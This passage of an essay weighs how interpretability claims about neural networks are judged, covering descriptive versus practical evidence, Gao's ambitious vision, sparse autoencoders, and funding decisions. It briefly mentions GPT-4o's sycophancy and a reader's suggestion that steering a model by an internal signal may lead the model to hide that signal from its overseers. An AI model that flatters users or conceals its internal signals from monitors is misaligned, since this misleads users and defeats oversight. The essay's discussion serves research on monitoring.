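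A predictable claim can be true and well supported, but it is weaker evidence that interpretability is making progress, because people would have believed it anyway. The narrower claim about sparsity is stronger evidence, since the older method could have performed better. But it needs a control as well as a comparison with the older method. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoder features from random networks can score nearly as well for interpretability as those from trained networks, so the advantage over the older method may come partly from the sparsity that the autoencoder imposes.

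A description of a network's internals can also be supported by evidence that using it works better than a method that ignores them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a network that outputs "yes" only when three independent conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds for one input in 1,000, so that one input in a billion gets a "yes". Someone who knows this structure can measure the three conditions separately. With 100,000 inputs, each estimate will typically be within about 10% of the truth and their product within about 17%. Someone who only counts "yes" outputs would need around 33 billion inputs to estimate the product as accurately.

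If the conditions were not independent, multiplying their probabilities would give the wrong answer, so an accurate estimate supports the description. The comparison also fairly tests a tool for estimating rare outputs, if it includes the best alternative. This matters because, in ARC's own experiments on small language models, a method inspired by its approach was better than simple sampling but no better than searching for inputs that cause the rare output.

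### Galileo's telescope

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responded to the pragmatic programme of Nanda's team with a story about Venetian glass. By 1600, glassmakers on Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles, which let people with poor eyesight go on working. In 1609 Galileo heard about a Dutch spyglass, built his own and soon improved the magnification from three times to twenty. He showed Venice's senators ships fifty miles away, hours before anyone could see them with the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, with no practical aim, and discovered moons around Jupiter.

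Bau wants interpretability researchers to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use. His laboratory also does practical work on detecting deception. He thinks the most important goal is to help people understand more in a world full of capable AI.

Davi, a reader, objected that the essay made Galileo look idly curious. Galileo had long worked on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited a paragraph to explain that Copernicus had proposed sixty years earlier that the Earth orbits the Sun, and that most philosophers had dismissed this as a trick for making calculations.

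Davi's correction changes which kind of research the story supports. Galileo had a question with rival answers, and moons circling Jupiter counted against the view that everything in the heavens circles the Earth. He didn't need to show that the moons were useful, but he did need people to believe that the telescope showed real objects. Spotting distant ships helped, because anyone could check a sighting by waiting for the ship to reach port. Success on a practical task with a checkable answer can therefore give people a reason to trust an instrument when they later use it to look at things nobody can check.

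Examples of curiosity-driven research that became useful don't show a funder how often this happens. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, encourages discouraged colleagues with a list of fields that people once considered irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption, and neural networks until recently. The list contains only successes, so someone could write the same one even if only one obscure field in fifty became important.

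Interpretability has had a smaller success of its own with induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in its input. Researchers first described them to explain how models learn from examples in a prompt. According to Orgad and colleagues, the discovery later influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of language model, because older models of that type lacked such a mechanism. A reviewer who insisted on immediate usefulness might have rejected the original description. But such influence on model design seems uncommon. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Mosbach and others, which found that when researchers cite interpretability papers, they usually don't credit them with changing how people train, design or evaluate models.

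### Does planning for impact prevent breakthroughs?

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post made a stronger version of Bau's argument, saying that researchers who keep asking how their work will have the most impact, or whether it will pay off within ten years, may steer themselves away from important discoveries. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it. The commenter also thought that a ten-year limit would create a feeling of scarcity that is bad for exploratory thinking.

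Others disagreed in the replies. One said that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risks from AI. Another pointed out that scientific curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that now worries people, so it is an unreliable guide to which research is good for the world.

Nanda's team anticipated the objection about breakthroughs and accepted part of it. The team thinks that the most important insights may well come from undirected work and that some of the field should do it. But it expects researchers to do more of this work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it, so it thinks the next researcher to choose a direction should probably choose something practical. The team bases this on its impression of the field and says it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering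 in particular is overcrowded.

The team's two-week limit on exploration is also flexible. Researchers can treat it as a date to check progress, and can make a deliberate decision to continue if they have signs of success or new ideas. The team would allow more time for work with slower feedback, such as designing new kinds of networks. It also accepts that Lindsey's team at Anthropic had good reasons to relax the limit.

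Setting a time limit on a project doesn't change how much evidence its claims need. The invented team's direction might still encode recognition even if the team gave up on it after two weeks, and spending two years on it would not make the team's description any more likely to be true. The disagreement is about how researchers should spend their time, and people on either side could accept the same test for the finished claim.

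### Could a strict standard for descriptions stifle research too?

Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding networks in his personal opinion piece *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several of the programmer's false assumptions at once. He also expects understanding to last, because people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new kind of model is about to break it.

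Gao still wants measurable progress. To test an explanation of a feature, he would use it to predict when the feature is active, put the predicted activations into the network, and check that the network performs as well as before. To test a circuit, he would use causal scrubbing or a better successor. But every existing interpretability method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures he and his colleagues can think of. Researchers therefore have to use weaker measures, and they make progress by moving to stronger ones.

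Researchers have a reason to avoid strict tests. A team might spend a year explaining a behaviour as well as an earlier paper did, but under a harder test. Readers who compare only the headline results will think nothing has improved. Gao sees this as a social problem and wants the field to value rigour much more.

His team's work shows the kind of progress he means. The indirect-object circuit has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves the feed-forward layers unexplained. Gao says his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The test is also slightly stricter, because the team replaces everything outside the circuit with averages from all the pretraining text instead of from sentences written for the task. But Gao's team trained new models to be easier to interpret, whereas Wang and colleagues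 studied one that already existed. The new circuits are therefore good evidence about the new models, though it is still uncertain how well the method will work on ordinary ones.

A journal that accepted only descriptions that passed the strongest known test would have nothing to publish. If every method scored zero, researchers also could not tell which of two methods was closer to working. The problem also arises in small models. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as challenging test cases for an ambitious vision of interpretability.

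Complete understanding may be impossible for a person. One commenter on Gao's essay argued that AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail that no human could hold it all. Looking up the relevant part for each question would not help much, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changed the answer. The commenter had once hoped that people could give strong but incomplete arguments instead, but backup components had made even that look difficult. ARC also doubts that humans can fully understand most networks, so it wants explanations that computers can use.

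The commenter nevertheless wanted most of the research that Gao describes to continue, as part of a varied portfolio. Research toward an unreachable goal can still be useful. A reviewer should not require every paper to reach that goal, or let a paper imply that it has.

### Objections to the separation itself

Orgad and colleagues hold that practical success is evidence that an insight is real, so someone who ignores usefulness when judging a description might be discarding evidence. They also point out that new methods in mainstream machine learning, unlike those in interpretability, have to show gains on established benchmarks, which have moved over time from toy problems to realistic tasks. Interpretability researchers have no agreed signal of success, so if they judged descriptions only by the field's own tests, they might fool themselves for years.

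Separate standards can still count a tool's practical success as evidence for a description, as long as the tool would probably have failed if the description were false. They rule out requiring practical success or treating it as sufficient. Gao's measures show that a field can have hard shared tests that are not practical tasks. But if researchers keep choosing easier measures because strict ones make their papers look unimpressive, Orgad and colleagues are right that the field needs some outside pressure.

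*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that people cannot keep the two standards apart for long. It describes two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for improving a chosen metric. Researchers who study activations do extra work and have to compete with people who simply prompt the model. When they lose, their project stops, regardless of what anyone learned from it. Only projects that beat the baseline survive, and eventually improvement on the metric is the only progress people can recognise.

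In an invented example, 20 of 100 projects produce a sound description and 20 beat the best simple method. If the two kinds of success are unrelated, about 4 projects will achieve both, so a funder who continues only the projects that beat the simple method will stop about 16 of the 20 with sound descriptions. If the two usually go together and 15 projects achieve both, the funder will stop only 5 of those 20.

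The critic and Orgad and colleagues therefore disagree partly about how often the same projects produce both sound descriptions and useful methods, which nobody seems to have measured. ROME is a reason not to assume that the two go together, because where tracing located a fact hardly predicted which edits would work, but it is a single case. The critic's main example, natural language autoencoders, does not show displacement either, since the researchers tested descriptive claims as well as practical ones.

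In one case, a metric changed what a group studies. Nanda's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks. It concluded that the technique was not useful enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into it, not that it was useless. This was a sensible use of the results, because the team was deciding where to put its effort, not whether descriptions based on autoencoders were true.

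The critic proposes that researchers be honest about which standard they are using and commit mainly to one. Labelling each claim would make the standard clear without forcing a project to choose. But if funders look only at the metric, labels in finished papers will not help projects that end before producing a paper.

### Support, publication and funding

Much of the argument about exploration combines three decisions that call for different information.

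| Decision | What it depends on | What the two standards contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim supported? | Whether the evidence fits the wording | Causal tests, predictions and controls for a description, and a comparison with simpler methods for a tool |
| Should the paper be published? | Support, and whether readers would gain from it | A reason to remove or narrow unsupported claims, but no ranking of the supported ones |
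| Does the work deserve funding? | The chance and size of future benefits, the cost, and what else the money could do | Evidence about how reliable earlier results are |

Researchers can use the two standards to answer only the first question. The sceptic who commented on ARC's plans and called superposition predictable was mostly raising the second, since a paper that confirms what everyone expects may teach readers little. Bau's argument and the reply from Nanda's team mostly concern the third.

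Potts keeps the first and third questions apart. He recommends judging interpretability claim by claim and is wary of dismissing a whole area. In August 2025 he wrote that he still had no success story in which interpretability had made AI safer. When ChatGPT's model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. Anthropic has since published its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which someone could reasonably count as a success story. His reasoning still holds, because weak evidence that interpretability is useful today is compatible with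 a good case for funding it.

Funders also have to choose projects before there is a claim to judge. Suppose one project has a 60% chance of a benefit worth 5 units, and another, equally expensive, has a 4% chance of a benefit worth 100. The expected benefits are 3 and 4, so the long shot is slightly better. If its real chance is 2%, its expected benefit falls to 2 and the safer project is better. A funder can't use a standard for finished claims to determine whether the chance is 2% or 4%. *Returning to ARC*, whose writer has rejoined the group as executive director, calls its search for mechanistic explanations an ambitious bet and expects it to grow rapidly. That is a judgement about the project's prospects, and someone could share it while thinking that ARC has not yet shown that its explanations work.

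People also disagree about how long exploratory research should have to produce results. A reader of Gao's essay suggested that "promising" should mean that research could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of work by AI systems. The same reader thought that practical methods can ultimately achieve less, because using a signal from inside a model to decide how to change it may encourage the model to hide that signal. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

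Evidence about tools helps with funding decisions, but how much it should count depends on the task. Marks is glad that researchers now test interpretability on practical applications, but he has been disappointed by the applications they chose, because interpretability often had no realistic chance of being especially useful for them. Suppose a promising method has a 10% chance of winning a certain contest and an unpromising one has a 5% chance. A loss then multiplies the odds that the method is promising by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which should hardly affect a funder's decision. The method still lost, so a paper should not claim that it is the best at that task.

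### Weaker claims instead of a weaker standard

Reviewers often want to be kind to early work, and one way is to accept less evidence for the same claim. Suppose the invented team has spent two weeks on its project and found that the reading predicts recognition for 200 new names, but has not intervened in the model. A lenient reviewer might allow the claim "the direction encodes recognition" because the work is exploratory. Later papers will cite that claim, and their readers won't know that the reviewer accepted less evidence for it.

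Alternatively, the team could publish early if it claimed less. It could report that the reading at one layer predicts recognition for 200 names it had not used to find the direction. It could then hypothesize that the model uses this reading to decide whether to answer, and predict that removing the direction would make the model decline fewer questions about invented people. A team with two years of experiments would also have to match its claims to its evidence, but it could claim much more.

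Under this rule, reviewers would judge each claim rather than the project as a whole, so calling a project exploratory would not excuse weak evidence for a claim about monitoring. This addresses the worry of people who want interpretability to be useful. The rule also protects exploratory researchers, who would have to beat a linear probe only if they claimed to have a better detector. It avoids the problem with the strongest measures too, since a paper on a circuit can report a weaker test as long as it names the test and does not claim to have explained the whole mechanism.

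Researchers could respond by claiming almost nothing, so even a small claim has to be falsifiable. The claim about 200 names is falsifiable because another group could try 200 more names and find that the reading predicts nothing.

A harder problem is that careful wording can put a team at a disadvantage. If two teams have the same evidence and one writes "encodes" where the other writes "predicts", the more careful team may get less attention and fewer citations. Gao describes the same problem with strict tests, and his call to value rigour more will not help the first team that follows it. To remove the disadvantage, reviewers would have to ask the less careful team to change its wording. That requires enough reviewers who can distinguish "encodes" from "predicts", and the pilot study by Joshi and colleagues suggests that overstatement is common.

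The rule also does nothing about true but trivial findings. A group could publish small, accurate descriptions of small networks for ten years without making an unsupported claim. Only editors and funders can decide when they have seen enough. A funder could give a small grant for the weak claim and ask the team to name in advance a stronger claim it hopes to make and an experiment to test it. The funder could then renew the grant if the team ran the experiment and reported the result honestly, even if it was negative. The invented team would get its second grant for swapping readings between celebrities and unknown John Smiths, whether or not its warning had outperformed any alternative.
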